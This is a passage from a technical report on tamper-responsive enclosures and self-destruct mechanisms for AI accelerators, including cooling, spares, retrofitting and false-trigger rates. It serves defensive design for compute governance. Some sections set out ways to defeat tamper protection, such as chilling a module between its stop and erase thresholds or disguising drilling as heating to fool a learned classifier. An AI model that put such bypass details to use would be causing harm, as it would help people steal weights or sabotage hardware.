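Physical destruction is easier to confirm than electrical damage. Petrie and colleagues consider nanothermite, a reactive material that produces intense heat, because it wouldn't require changing the chip's design. The damage would be obvious to an inspector and might also prevent an intruder from studying the design. Electrical damage is invisible from the outside, so an inspector would have to power up the chip or examine it under a microscope to confirm that it no longer works.

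Petrie and colleagues also warn that reactive materials could complicate manufacturing and create safety problems. Petrie and Aarne call the approach more experimental than capacitors or antifuses. Neither report gives a measured destruction time or the device size an accelerator would need.

Pyrotechnic microdevices, which are very small components containing reactive material, are at a similar stage for accelerators. The BSides Las Vegas talk on destroying GPUs says they show promise but often need complex manufacturing, special materials and considerable investment. Military equipment has used thermite to protect memory chips, but this doesn't show that a reactive material could safely spend years beside a chip as hot as a GPU.

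### Electronics that vanish

The best-known research on physical self-destruction concerned battlefield electronics rather than AI accelerators. In January 2013, DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Vanishing Programmable Resources. DARPA's *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013) explains that cheap electronics had become common on the battlefield and that troops could almost never recover every device, so an enemy might reuse or study those left behind. The programme sought devices that worked about as well as commercial electronics but would physically disappear on command, according to DARPA's *Vanishing Programmable Resources*.

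Fortune (2015) reported that DARPA set aside about $18 million. IBM received $3.45 million to develop a glass base that would shatter on a radio signal, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Chip Will Self Destruct (If DARPA Can Get It To)*. PARC, a research company owned by Xerox, received $2.1 million for a similar idea.

PARC built a working demonstration using electronics on glass with high internal stress, similar to the stress that makes a car's safety glass break into small pieces. Heating the glass starts a crack, and the stress then breaks up the whole sheet along with the electronics on it.

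In September 2015, PARC demonstrated this several dozen times at a DARPA event, where visitors triggered the destruction with a laser pointer. PARC's *DARPA-Funded Vanishing Electronics Offers Commercial Promise in Personal Data Protection* gives the time as a couple of seconds, while a Lyncean Group summary gives it as up to ten. Descriptions of the fragments also differ. Fortune mentions thousands of pieces, while PARC describes particles too small to see.

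DARPA's programme manager said in an article on I-Connect007 that other teams in the programme had made small polymer panels that turn directly from solid to gas. Such panels could form the body of a disposable device, but losing its casing wouldn't disable a chip.

Even the faster figure, a couple of seconds, is slow for a tamper response. A drill moving at 10 mm per second would travel 20 mm in two seconds, which may be enough to reach the firing circuit. But the intruder probably can't stop the glass from cracking once it starts, so the time before the crack starts matters more than the total time.

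The technology would also have to scale from small demonstration devices to a large accelerator package. PARC says its approach is compatible with ordinary electronics and manufacturing processes. But glass conducts heat poorly, and heat makes this glass shatter, so it is an awkward base for a chip that gives off 1,200 watts.

### The detonator tests

The August 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk presented a method that uses commercial detonators and is meant to avoid this development work. It argued that physical destruction protects better than zeroization because an intruder with enough time can image a chip or extract secrets from it. It described the method as reliable and "suitable for immediate deployment".

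The test results don't support that description. The talk listed eight tests on NVIDIA P100 cards, of which six used commercial detonators:

| Outcome of the detonator tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Chip pulverized | 2 |
| Chip dislodged | 1 |
| Little or no effect, or unclear | 3 |

The other two tests used other explosives and destroyed the chip.

The six tests show that the result depends heavily on the arrangement. Because the arrangements differed, the overall 50% failure rate may not apply to the best one. However, the talk reports only one test of each, and one success is weak evidence of reliability, because a mechanism that works only 5% of the time could still succeed on its only test.

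Dislodging the chip is also a poor outcome for the defender, because a chip that comes off its board in one piece may still hold secrets in permanent memory, and a skilled technician might be able to mount it on another board.

The tests did not include a tamper sensor, so they measured only what happened after someone deliberately set off the explosive. They did not show whether an alarm would come in time or how often there would be a false alarm. The talk cites detonators' long record in oil and gas wells as evidence of their reliability, but that record covers only the detonator, not an assembly that spends years in a server with sensors attached and technicians working nearby.

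The method poses considerable legal and safety problems. Licensed specialists carried out the tests under federal, state and local permits. According to the BSides Las Vegas talk, an organisation using the method might need trained staff, permits to store and handle detonators, shipping approval, and a plan for disposing of old hardware. It would also need containment that protects people even when someone deliberately opens the device.

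Developing a sealed unit that people could transport and use without a licence remains future work, according to the talk. Until such a unit exists, a data centre with 10,000 protected accelerators would contain 10,000 explosive devices. An accidental explosion could injure a technician, and an explosion after a theft could injure the thief, the police or whoever bought the stolen card. Electrical methods avoid most of this danger, which is a strong reason to try them first.

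### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they leave behind and how much work the chipmaker must do. In this table, "untested" means the proposals give no measured time on an accelerator.

| Method | What it destroys | Speed | Can anyone reverse it? | New chip design? | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroization | Keys and other secrets | Microseconds to seconds | Reloaded keys or leaked firmware may restore use | Usually no | None |
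| Damage to a PUF cover | The key | As soon as the damage changes the key | Leaked firmware may restore use | Usually no | None |
| Antifuses | Many compute circuits | Untested | Unknown at scale | Yes | Low |
| Overvoltage | Circuits the surge reaches | Untested | Probably not | No | Low if enclosed |
| Self-destructing PUF | The key circuit | Untested | Not the key, but the rest survives | Yes | Low |
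| Nanothermite | The chip | Untested | No, if the die is destroyed | No | Heat and fire |
| Stressed glass | Electronics on the glass | About 2 to 10 seconds on small devices | No | Probably | Glass fragments |
| Detonator | The chip in some tests | Untested with an alarm | No, if the chip is pulverized | No | Explosion |

Antifuses look like the best candidate for future accelerators because they cause damage inside the circuits the owner wants to use. Overvoltage is the only electrical option covered here that could damage the compute circuits of an existing accelerator. Either method should accompany zeroization, because erasing the keys protects the secrets even if the larger discharge fails.

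The designer has to show that the mechanism works, but each full test destroys an accelerator. To be 95% confident that it works at least 99% of the time, a manufacturer would need 299 successful tests in a row. At an assumed $30,000 each, the accelerators for those tests would cost about $9 million. Chips that fail quality checks could replace many of them, provided their faults don't affect the result.

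Tests on samples can't reveal a broken connection in the unit a customer receives. Antifuses have an advantage because the manufacturer could add a few spares to each chip and program them before delivery. This would confirm that the chip's programming circuit works without using the antifuses that disable it. A capacitor can allow a similar partial check, since the manufacturer can discharge it safely into a test load. With nanothermite or a detonator, the manufacturer can check the wiring but can't test the destructive part without using it up.

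## Fitting the mechanism to a hot, networked accelerator

A bank module gives off little heat and exchanges short messages with its host. Petrie and colleagues point out that an enclosure for a GPU would have to let out far more heat and accommodate more numerous or more delicate data connections. It would also get hot enough to change the tamper sensors' calibration. These demands conflict with security because a thick wall traps heat and a probe could enter through any opening for coolant or cables.

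### How much heat has to get out

The simplest enclosure would be a solid metal wall pressed against the chip, with the cooler on the outside. Petrie and colleagues estimate how hot a 700-watt chip would get behind 2 cm of copper. The temperature difference across the wall is

Δ*T* = *PL* / (*kA*),

where *P* is the heat in watts, *L* is the wall's thickness, *k* is how well the metal conducts heat (401 watts per metre per degree for copper) and *A* is the area of the die. For a die of 820 mm², this gives 700 × 0.02 / (401 × 0.00082), or about 42 °C. If the outside of the wall were at 20 °C, the die would be at 62 °C, which a processor can tolerate.

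Accelerators have since become much hotter. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* say NVIDIA's Rubin GPU will use 2,300 watts, up from the 1,800 watts first announced. NVIDIA's own planning guide allows 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs at the highest power setting, or about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the CPUs, switches and other parts.

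The same formula gives these differences across 2 cm of copper:

| Accelerator | Heat | Through 820 mm² | Through 1,640 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and colleagues' example | 700 W | 42 °C | 21 °C |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,200 W | 73 °C | 36 °C |
| NVIDIA Rubin (reported) | 2,300 W | 140 °C | 70 °C |

Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each have two compute dies, so the last column fits them better if each die is about as large as the one in the example.

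The outside of the wall would also be warmer than 20 °C. NVIDIA designs its Vera Rubin racks for coolant that arrives at 45 °C, because outdoor air can often cool water to that temperature without chillers. A B200 behind 2 cm of copper would then reach about 81 °C, and a Rubin about 115 °C. Processors typically have to slow down at roughly 90 to 100 °C. The formula ignores the joints between layers, which would raise these temperatures, and the sideways spread of heat through a wide copper plate, which would lower them. Even so, a thick copper wall looks unworkable for the newest chips.

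### Four ways to cool a sealed accelerator

Petrie and Aarne describe two places for the boundary. It can run between the chip and its cooler, or it can surround both and let air or liquid carry the heat out.

A boundary under the cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A 2 mm sheet of copper would add only 7 °C for a Rubin, but a bare metal sheet can't sense tampering, and a mesh needs electrical insulation between its tracks. The PUF cover that Immler and colleagues tested is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. If it conducted heat like ordinary plastic, at about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, a B200's heat would create a temperature difference of more than 900 °C across it. Even if three-quarters of the thickness were copper, the difference would exceed 200 °C.

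Silicon is a more promising material for this layer. Half a millimetre of it would raise a B200's temperature by about 3 °C, plus whatever the bond adds. A sensor die like the one on AMD's Versal TR chips would protect the back of an accelerator's compute die, but the memory stacks and circuit board would need other defences.

Air cooling needs larger openings. Removing 1,200 watts with air that warms by 20 °C takes about 50 litres of air per second. Petrie and colleagues suggest blowing the air at high pressure through compressed, metal-coated foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor would monitor the foam's exact shape, so drilling through it would raise an alarm. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and fans disturb radio sensors.

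Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings. Water that warms by 10 °C removes the same 1,200 watts at a flow of 1.7 litres per minute. The flow for a Rubin would fit through a pipe about 6 mm wide at 2 metres per second. Cooling a whole 227-kilowatt rack through one pipe at that speed would take a pipe about 6 cm wide, which could admit much larger tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a porous barrier, similar to the foam, in the coolant's path. Such a barrier would also slow the flow and could clog.

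A closed loop avoids the open path by circulating coolant entirely inside the enclosure and passing its heat to outside coolant through the walls of a heat exchanger. Data centres already do this on a larger scale, with a unit that transfers heat from the racks' coolant to a separate loop for the building. The disadvantages are that the exchanger adds a few degrees of temperature difference and that most designs need a pump inside the enclosure, which nobody could replace without opening the enclosure.

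Warm coolant also makes the sensors harder to calibrate, because their readings drift with temperature. A reference reading taken at working temperature would be wrong once someone unplugged the accelerator and it cooled. The designer would probably need references for a range of temperatures and a thermometer whose readings an attacker couldn't falsify. Mounting the mesh near the coolant inlet might help, because the temperature there should depend less on the chip's workload.

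Petrie and colleagues think existing enclosures can probably be adapted to the heat, but they call for thermal calculations on specific designs. Neither of the two flexHEG reports includes a test of a cooling method.

### Where to draw the boundary

The number of links that cross the boundary depends on what is inside it. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine NVLink switch trays. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip in the rack.

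| Boundary | GPUs inside | NVLink connections that cross it | Who has to cooperate | How staff replace a faulty GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 18 | The chipmaker | As they do now |
| Board | 2, with a CPU | 36 | The board designer | By replacing two GPUs |
| Tray | 4, with two CPUs | 72 | The server maker | By replacing four GPUs |
| Rack | 72, with 36 CPUs | None | The rack maker or data centre | They can't, if the rack stays sealed |

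Data that crosses the boundary needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Dedicated circuits can do this work instead, as they do on Vera Rubin. But according to NVIDIA, NVLink on that platform carries 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, twice as much as on Blackwell. A separate rule-checking processor on this path would therefore need to be very fast. The network links that leave the rack carry about a ninth as much in each direction.

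Encryption also interferes with NVIDIA's NVLink switches, which do some of the arithmetic that combines results from different GPUs and can't do it on encrypted data. Petrie and Aarne conclude that switches that do this arithmetic would have to be protected nodes too, able to decrypt the data and encrypt the results. If each compute tray has its own enclosure, the nine switch trays therefore also need protection, unless the operator gives up doing arithmetic in the switches.

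A larger enclosure is probably quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip and can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues provides some precedent at rack level. It calls for shielded racks that meet a US National Security Agency specification, although these contain radio signals rather than detect intruders. But a larger surface has more room for flaws, and an attacker who defeats one rack enclosure gets 72 GPUs. If an attack on an enclosure cost $100,000, for example, the attacker would pay $100,000 per GPU with chip-level enclosures, $25,000 with trays and about $1,400 with racks.

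The tray looks like a good compromise for Vera Rubin. Its compute trays have no fans, internal cables or hoses, and coolant enters through quick-disconnect fittings, which should leave fewer openings to protect. Having no fans also removes the main disturbance in the radio tests. A tray enclosure would surround the CPUs and their memory, the target of the recent memory-bus attacks, but it would have to be thin so that racks can stay dense. Petrie and Aarne note that dense racks keep the cables between GPUs short, which reduces delay and cost.

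### Why sealed hardware needs spares

Hardware in large AI clusters fails often. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78% of them to hardware, including 30.1% to GPU faults and 17.2% to faults in the GPUs' memory.

Meta's interruption rate has since fallen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, counting eight GPUs per server. Hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions in the newer job, and GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%.

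Newer chips may fail more often at first. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s. Ten of them produced GPU error codes, a rate equivalent to 13% of the GPUs per year. The equivalent annual rates for faults in the GPU or its memory are about 8% for Llama 3 and at least 3% for the newer Meta job.

Many of these faults don't require anyone to open the hardware. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting the job on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. NVIDIA's standard response to all ten of the GPU errors in Lablup's cluster was a restart or reset. Meta can also locate most faults remotely. Its diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures.

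Other faults need repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% per month in IBM's AI clusters, and many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 89 of 99 recorded failures were resolved automatically, but this included moving work to healthy machines while the broken ones waited for repair. A sealed enclosure would allow this kind of recovery only until no healthy machines were left.

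None of these sources gives the rate of permanent GPU faults, so the next table assumes either 1% or 3% per year. It treats faults as independent and covers four years of use.

| GPUs in the enclosure | Chance of at least one permanent fault at 1% per year | At 3% per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 11% |
| 2 | 8% | 22% |
| 4 | 15% | 39% |
| 72 | 94% | More than 99.9% |

If 3% of its GPUs failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about eight in four years on average. To be 95% sure of having enough working GPUs at the end, an operator would need to treat 13 of the 72 as spares. At 1% per year, six spares would be enough.

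The loss of computing power depends on the job. If a job could run on any number of working GPUs, the rack would lose only about 6% of its computing power on average over the four years, even at the higher rate. If the job needed a fixed number, the 13 spares would take up 18% of the rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an acceptable extra cost for the whole mechanism might be 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political support. Spares alone could use up most of that 20%, although operators of ordinary racks also pay for replacement parts.

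Clusters already keep some spares. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers out of 63, but staff could repair a faulty server and return it to service. NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin racks so that technicians can replace trays while the rest of the rack keeps working, but permanently sealing a rack would prevent this. The racks can also keep running with some trays missing, which would help if they were sealed.

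The network's layout also affects how much one failed accelerator disrupts the others. When every GPU connects through central switches, as in NVIDIA's racks, the others can keep working after one fails. Google arranges its TPU accelerators in a grid, where Petrie and Aarne expect a single failed device to cause routing problems. In either layout, the failure of a shared pump or power supply could disable many working accelerators at once.

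Testing hardware before sealing it could remove some of the worst units. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, though some of those exclusions were precautionary. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. A manufacturer could run each rack or tray at full load for several weeks, replace the faulty parts, and only then arm the tamper response.

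For board or tray enclosures, staff could instead replace the whole sealed unit. At a permanent fault rate of 3% per GPU per year, 39% of trays would have a faulty GPU within four years. Replacing each of those trays would also remove up to three working GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* accepts that blocking repairs may be worth the cost but recommends minimizing that cost.

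### Building it in or adding it later

A chipmaker could build the rule-checking processor and the tamper protection into the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne expect this to give the best security, because signals that stay on the die are much harder to alter. Diverting unprotected chips from the factory would also be harder, since the processor and the compute circuits would be made together. But this approach requires the chipmaker's cooperation and can't protect accelerators that already exist.

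Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would also take 3.7 to 7.9 years to have an effect. Adding the hardware to all the leading designs might take 1 to 4 years. After the new chips launch, the older generation would stay useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. If a chipmaker started in December 2026, the end of that period would fall between about August 2030 and late 2034.

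The early date is probably too optimistic. The length of the design stage is a rough guess, and Petrie and Aarne mention reports that major changes to NVIDIA's chips take three years. If design takes three years, the range becomes 5.7 to 6.9 years, or mid-2032 to late 2033. The estimate for the second stage also depends on the world's computing power continuing to grow as quickly as it has. If growth slowed, older chips would remain a significant share of the total for longer.

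Retrofitting avoids the wait for a new chip. A third party could add a rule-checking processor in a spare expansion slot or replace a component that already plugs in. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller. This is practical, since Amazon already uses its own controller in its NVL72 racks. However, large cloud companies might have to give up custom network hardware they have built.

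A replacement controller could block a training run across many racks, but it wouldn't detect most of the traffic within a rack, because the 72 GPUs there exchange data over NVLink without using the controller. It might be able to read the GPUs' memory directly, although in 2025 NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked such access by other companies' devices.

Retrofitted parts are also easier to disconnect, so they depend more on the enclosure. The enclosure would have to fit around finished hardware without blocking its cooling or connectors, which favours enclosing a tray or rack rather than a chip. A retrofitted self-destruct mechanism would have to use something like overvoltage instead of antifuses. Owners who might later want to remove the controls would have to hand over their accelerators for retrofitting, or let someone supervise it.

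A simpler retrofit could come sooner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that existing H100s could get tamper-evident seals and new firmware that does some of the rule checks. This would suit inspections but not treaty enforcement.

The delay matters because every year of production adds unprotected accelerators, which can still train and run smaller models after newer chips replace them at the frontier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore describes retrofitting as especially valuable and major chip redesigns as less promising.

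## False triggers and their cost

A false trigger is a tamper response that fires when nobody is tampering. It usually erases only the keys in a bank's security module, but it ruins an accelerator built to self-destruct.

The IBM 4769, a security module used by banks, is a close comparison for an AI accelerator. According to IBM (2021), if anything triggers one of its tamper sensors, "by tampering or accident", the card erases the key that proves it is genuine. The card can't run without that key, and the key can't be recovered, so the customer needs a new card even though the silicon is undamaged.

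### What can set off the alarm

IBM tells customers to keep the 4769 within these limits:

| | In use | In storage | During shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 5 to 40 °C | 1 to 60 °C | −34 to 60 °C |
| Relative humidity | 8 to 85% | 5 to 80% | 5 to 100% |

An unheated warehouse could fall below the card's minimum storage temperature on a winter night. IBM also warns about aircraft holds and parked vehicles, and ships the card in foam with gel bags that steady its temperature. Other hazards IBM lists for transit include vibration, hard knocks, crushing, bending and piercing. Even careful packing doesn't guarantee that the card will arrive unharmed, according to the manual. Customers needn't worry about X-ray scanners, because the card has no X-ray sensor.

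Sensitivity to movement depends on the design. Entrust says movement and vibration don't trigger the alarm on its Connect module, which relies on switches under the lid.

Batteries keep a module's sensors running at all times, so a technician can trigger an alarm even while the module is lying on a bench. According to an IBM coprocessor manual on ManualsLib, touching the circuits with a conductive tool can permanently disable the card, and a drop in voltage counts as tampering. On the 4769, inserting replacement batteries backwards cuts the power and erases the key. Obermaier and Immler write in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that batteries also rule out long storage and complicate shipping.

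Worn-out parts can also cause false triggers, because a device can't distinguish a broken sensor from one that an attacker has disabled. Entrust's Solo XC module erases its unprotected secrets when a sensor fails. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* for Luna 7 modules lists the failure of a timing component in the same category as extreme heat.

Data errors can have the same effect without any physical disturbance. The Luna module invalidates all the customer's keys if the key that encrypts them fails its checksum. In an accelerator, a faulty firmware update could cause such an error in every unit that received it.

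Halak, Hall and colleagues point out in *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* (2022) that accidental damage to a PUF cover is worse than damage to an ordinary mesh because it stops the device from working.

Losing one module can do far more harm than its price suggests. In 2009, Germany's electronic health card project lost the root key behind its certificates when a hardware security module (HSM) failed, according to a news report relayed in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss* (Gutmann, 2009). Without the key, the project could neither issue new certificates nor revoke old ones. Kelm (2009) replied that this was a test system and that the loss affected only a few hundred test cards. Neither message mentions a tamper sensor as the cause, so the incident illustrates the effects of losing a key, not how often false triggers occur.

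The IBM, Entrust and Thales manuals describe many causes of false triggers but give no rates. A designer could ask those companies for their return records. A designer could also ask makers of payment terminals, because their devices also erase keys when someone opens them and get much rougher handling than a bank module.

### The arithmetic of a large fleet

Without a measured rate of false triggers, any estimate of their cost has to assume one. If 0.1% of accelerators destroyed themselves by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is $3 million a year. The operator would probably lose many more accelerators to ordinary hardware faults.

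A false-trigger rate of 0.1% a year is hard to achieve. The PUF cover described earlier produces an averaged reading every 0.384 seconds, or about 82 million a year if it runs continuously. If any single reading could fire the mechanism, meeting the 0.1% rate would require that no more than about one reading in 80 billion be wrong.

A low false-trigger rate would take a long time to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1% per year, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 accelerator-years without a false trigger, such as 1,000 sealed accelerators running for three years.

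Now suppose one real attack also triggers the mechanism that year. Of the 101 triggers, 99% are false. Staff who investigate them will soon expect to find an accident, which helps an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

A high rate of false triggers also helps a state that is secretly practising attacks on its own accelerators. If 100 false triggers a year are normal, chance alone will produce 120 or more in about 3% of years, so a state that destroyed 20 accelerators in failed attacks could plausibly call them accidents. If only 10 a year were normal, 20 more would be obvious. Inspectors could look for drill holes in the enclosures, but an attack with heat or cold may leave no mark.

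The cost of false triggers can depend more on the size of the enclosure than on the price of the chip. A larger enclosure probably has more sensors, and any one of them can raise a false alarm that destroys everything inside. The table compares a fixed false-alarm rate per enclosure with a rate that grows with the number of GPUs inside.

| Enclosure | GPUs lost per year at 0.1% per enclosure | GPUs lost per year at 0.1% for each GPU inside |
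|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 100 | 100 |
| Tray of 4 | 100 | About 400 |
| Rack of 72 | 100 | About 7,000 |

In the worst case, false triggers would destroy 7% of the fleet every year. A rack-sized enclosure therefore needs either a far lower false-alarm rate per sensor or a way to disable only the GPUs near the alarm.

### Requiring sensors to agree

Voting, in which at least two sensors must agree before the accelerator is destroyed, would reduce these losses. As before, there are three independent sensors, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, but each now has a 95% chance of detecting an intrusion. If *f* is the false-alarm probability for one sensor, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)³, and the chance that at least two do is 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³. Replacing *f* with 95% gives the corresponding chances of detection.

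| Rule for firing | False triggers per year | Accelerators lost per year, out of 100,000 | Intrusions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.1% | 100 | 95% |
| Any one of three | 0.3% | 300 | 99.99% |
| At least two of three | 0.0003% | 0.3 | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.0000001% | 0.0001 | 85.7% |

If two sensors had to detect tampering before an accelerator destroyed itself, a state that broke into all 100,000 accelerators would keep about 700 working ones, compared with about 12 if a single sensor could trigger the self-destruct. Neither number would be enough for a large training programme. But under the two-sensor rule, a thief trying to steal a model's weights would succeed about once in 140 attempts instead of once in 8,000.

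These figures depend on the sensors being independent, but a failed pump would heat all three and make their readings drift together. If 10% of each sensor's false alarms had a cause common to all three, the two-of-three rule would produce about 10 false triggers a year in the fleet instead of 0.3.

Shared causes also reduce detection. If 1% of intrusions began with a method that disabled all three sensors, such as deep cold, even the any-one rule would miss slightly more than 1% of intrusions, about 80 times as many as in the table. A designer therefore has to heat, chill and shake the complete enclosure and record which sensors fail together.

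Faults can also accumulate. In a sealed enclosure, nobody can replace a sensor stuck in its alarm state, and from then on one more false alarm fires the mechanism. Over four years, about 5 accelerators in the fleet would have two stuck sensors, but yearly sensor repairs would reduce that to about 1. An accelerator could report its first stuck sensor so that the operator could safely retire the accelerator, but an attacker who could imitate that fault might then get the mechanism disarmed.

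### Responding in steps

Another remedy is to save destruction for the clearest evidence of an attack. Thales describes how the Luna module responds in steps as it heats up:

| Module temperature | Response |
|---|---|
| 75 °C | It sends a warning |
| 80 °C | It stops and stays stopped until it cools, then needs a restart |
| Above 88 °C | It erases temporary memory and some login data, and wipes the key-encryption data if the customer has chosen that option |

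The operator has a chance to fix the cooling before anything is lost. Thales disables the more drastic wipe by default on its SafeNet Luna network modules, so a tamper event normally locks the module until a security officer clears the event.

These milder steps leave more for an intruder to attack. The same module stops below −2 °C but doesn't treat cold as a serious attack until −40 °C. Some memory chips keep their data for minutes at −30 °C after losing power, so an intruder could chill the module to a temperature between those two limits and then try to reach the memory. The tamper sensors stay on while the module is stopped, but erasing the keys might take longer in the cold.

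An accelerator could use a similar scheme:

| Response | Possible cause | What an intruder still has |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Overheating | A working accelerator with its secrets |
| Zeroization | Abnormal voltage or a failed sensor | Working hardware that leaked firmware might revive |
| Self-destruct | A broken mesh | A ruined accelerator |

A broken mesh should probably trigger destruction immediately, because a drill leaves no time to try a milder response. If the accelerator overheats, it can lock and wait instead, because heat alone neither reveals the weights nor removes a usage limit. But the mesh must stay active, and any drift the heat causes in the mesh's readings must not be able to hide a hole.

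It is harder to be lenient about a flat battery, because a mechanism that enforces a treaty still has to fire before the battery dies, even though most flat batteries will result from neglect. If the mechanism only protects secrets, erasing them is enough.

### Learning what is normal

With a fixed threshold, every unusual reading triggers the same response. Halak and colleagues instead trained software to recognise what was happening to a device. They put a Raspberry Pi in a closed case with sensors for light, temperature, pressure, humidity and movement, and recorded 10,000 data points for each of six conditions: normal use indoors, normal use outdoors, heating, freezing, drilling and opening the case.

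The system has a separate model trained to recognize each condition. If a reading matches more than one model, another classifier selects one. If it matches none, the system treats the reading as an unknown attack.

The system's response depends on the type of attack it detects. For drilling, freezing or an open case, it first overwrites secrets in working memory. For heating or an unknown attack, it moves the keys into protected memory and suspends sensitive work. It then checks again, and if the attack is still under way, it deletes the keys and powers down. If the alarm was false, the device can retrieve its keys and resume work.

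In tests, the prototype detected heating to about 60 °C, a drill, an open lid and a freezing spray. The best model of normal indoor use was about 96% accurate. None of the models classified attack data as normal, so the best model's errors were normal readings that it flagged as abnormal.

A 4% error rate is far too high for a self-destruct mechanism. At one check an hour, it would reject about one normal reading a day on each accelerator. Requiring a second check to agree would still leave about 14 false alarms a year per accelerator if the errors were independent. The true number would probably be higher, because readings taken close together tend to be alike.

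The system can also mistake harmless events for attacks if they weren't in its training data. When the team repeatedly shook the case, the system reported an unknown attack, and a lorry journey might have the same effect. For an accelerator, the training data would have to include shipping, installation, different workloads and cooling faults, and would need updating as the sensors aged.

A learned classifier also adds a new risk, because attackers can try to fool it. Halak and colleagues noticed that the system's first response to heating temporarily leaves the keys in working memory. An attacker could therefore heat the case while drilling, hoping the system would classify the attack as heating alone. The team carried out this combined attack, used the results to generate 50,000 similar data points, and found that the system misclassified 8% of them. This error rate applies to individual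 data points and does not measure how many break-ins would succeed.

After retraining with these examples, the system classified all of them correctly. This is encouraging, but the team tested the new version only against the same kind of attack. An attacker with a copy of the device could look for a different combination.

The device's power-saving mode is another possible weakness, because only the motion sensor is active while it sleeps. An attacker who slowly chilled the case without moving it might not wake the system.

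A classifier would be safer as an addition to the mesh than as a replacement for it. It could choose between a warning and a lock when conditions were unusual but the mesh was intact, while a broken mesh would fire the destruct circuit directly. An attacker would then gain nothing by making drilling look like heat to the classifier, because breaking the mesh would still trigger the destruct circuit.

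### Recovering after a false trigger

Locked or erased hardware can return to service if someone establishes that the alarm was false. Entrust lets customers restart a Solo XC module if they find the cause and consider it harmless, and if their security policy permits a restart. If they can't find the cause, they must treat the module as compromised and either destroy it or return it to Entrust for destruction.

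On Thales' Luna network module, a tamper event can destroy a key that adds an extra layer of encryption. According to Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*, the next reboot automatically recovers it. If the reboot doesn't recover the key, the customer has to restore a backup onto a new or remanufactured module. However, whatever allows the reboot to rebuild the key must survive the tamper event, so an intruder could look for it.

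If an accelerator has a usage limit, someone other than the owner would have to authorise its recovery, just as they would have to authorise disarming the self-destruct mechanism for service. That party would have trouble telling an accident from a skilled break-in.

Restoring accelerators after apparent accidents also makes failed attacks cheaper. If an attack works once in 100 attempts and every failure destroys an accelerator, the attacker loses 99 accelerators, worth about $3 million, for each success. If inspectors mistook nine out of ten failures for accidents and restored those accelerators, the attacker would lose only about 10. The attacker would also learn from each attempt.

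### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Someone who wants to harm the owner can deliberately trigger the self-destruct mechanism. An employee could chill a sensor with freezing spray, remove a battery or damage a mesh. A rival could interfere with a shipment. Thales' network module has a button on the back that erases the customer's keys, and the button registers a press even when the module is switched off.

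Halak and colleagues accept that no design can fully prevent sabotage, because someone with physical access can destroy a device or shut it down anyway. An insider could wreck an ordinary accelerator with a hammer. Self-destruct adds to the danger when it makes sabotage faster, more widespread or easier to pass off as an accident. If 99% of triggers are false, staff will expect any trigger to be an accident.

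The cooling system is the most worrying target. A saboteur who broke into its controls over the network could overheat thousands of accelerators without entering the building. Ordinary accelerators would slow down or shut off, but those designed to self-destruct when overheated would be permanently lost. If overheating only locked the accelerators, the saboteur would have to break each one's protective mesh by hand to destroy it, which would take about as much work as smashing it with a hammer.

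A malicious component could also trigger the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest guarding against hidden backdoors by including rule-checking processors from several manufacturers that check one another's results. They warn that this may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the accelerator. If any one processor could fire the destruct circuit, a single dishonest supplier could destroy the whole fleet. Requiring two of three processors to agree would prevent this unless two suppliers cooperated or their processors shared the same flaw.

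### How much loss is acceptable

Petrie and Aarne want false triggers to be rare but don't set a maximum rate. One can be estimated from their rough tolerances for added cost. If accelerators stay in use for four years and the operator replaces each one lost, a false-trigger rate of 0.1% per year adds about 0.4% to the cost of the hardware. The next table shows the rate that would use up each tolerance.

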